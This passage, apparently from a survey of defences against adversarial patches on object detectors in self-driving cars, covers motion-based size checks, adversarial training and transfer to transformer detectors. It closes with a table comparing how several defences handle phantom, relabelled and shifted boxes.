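A simple calculation shows how movement can contradict a label. When a car drives a distance $m$ towards a stationary object, and the object's box grows from a height of $p_1$ to $p_2$ pixels, the object's real height is

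$$h = \frac{m\, p_1\, p_2}{f\,(p_2 - p_1)}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000, suppose a box grows from 25 to 37.5 pixels while the car drives 10 metres. The object is then 0.75 metres tall, which fits a stop sign but not an adult. A stop sign that the detector labels as a person would fail this check, and so would a car labelled as a bus. The calculation depends on accurate boxes, so a patch that also changed their size could defeat it.

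A false sign is much harder to catch by checking size and motion, because a poster such as DiffSign's has a plausible size and stands still like a real sign. A depth sensor could reveal a shifted box if the system gives its readings priority over the camera's.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, also a defence against delay, did poorly against patches in the *Segment and Complete* tests. It raised mAP under attack by only about four points and lowered it on clean images by nearly nine. On the APRICOT photographs, the retrained detector reported the attackers' chosen phantoms slightly more often than the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues say longer training might have helped, but each pass through COCO took about 32 hours on ten GPUs.

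Winter and colleagues found that training a detector on a mixture of strong attacks, some aimed at the position of boxes and others at their class, worked better than training on any single attack. A likely reason is that detectors compute positions and classes separately, so training against errors in one may not protect the other.

However, their benchmark leaves out patches. A detector trained to tolerate small changes across the whole image may still fail when an attacker can choose any colours in one region. *PBCAT* (2025) trains detectors against physical attacks, including patches and adversarial textures, and argues that most earlier defences cover only patches, the simplest case.

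The attacks in Winter and colleagues' benchmark transferred poorly to transformer-based detectors, so switching to one might stop an attacker who has guessed the wrong model. It offers little protection if the attacker knows which model is in use. When Zheng and colleagues made patches for each of 11 detectors, the transformer-based Deformable DETR did worst, with an average precision of 4.56 for people.

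The table summarises what each defence offers against phantom, relabelled and shifted boxes. It omits the retraining and caps designed to prevent delay, which limit the number of boxes without checking whether the boxes are correct.

| Defence | Phantom object | Wrong label | Shifted box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | Fell from 11 to 3 of 138 photographs | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
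| DetectorGuard | Not covered; uncertified extension proposed | Not covered | Not covered if the box still accounts for the object |
| ObjectSeeker | Not covered | Right label certified, wrong one may remain | IoU above 0.5 certified for distant patches only |
| Label against motion (PercepGuard) | Not its main purpose | Main purpose | Not its main purpose |
| Context, surface and light (Nassi and colleagues) | Aimed at projected images | Not its purpose | Not its purpose |
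| Training on mixed attacks (Winter and colleagues) | Not tested with patches | Not tested with patches | Not tested with patches |
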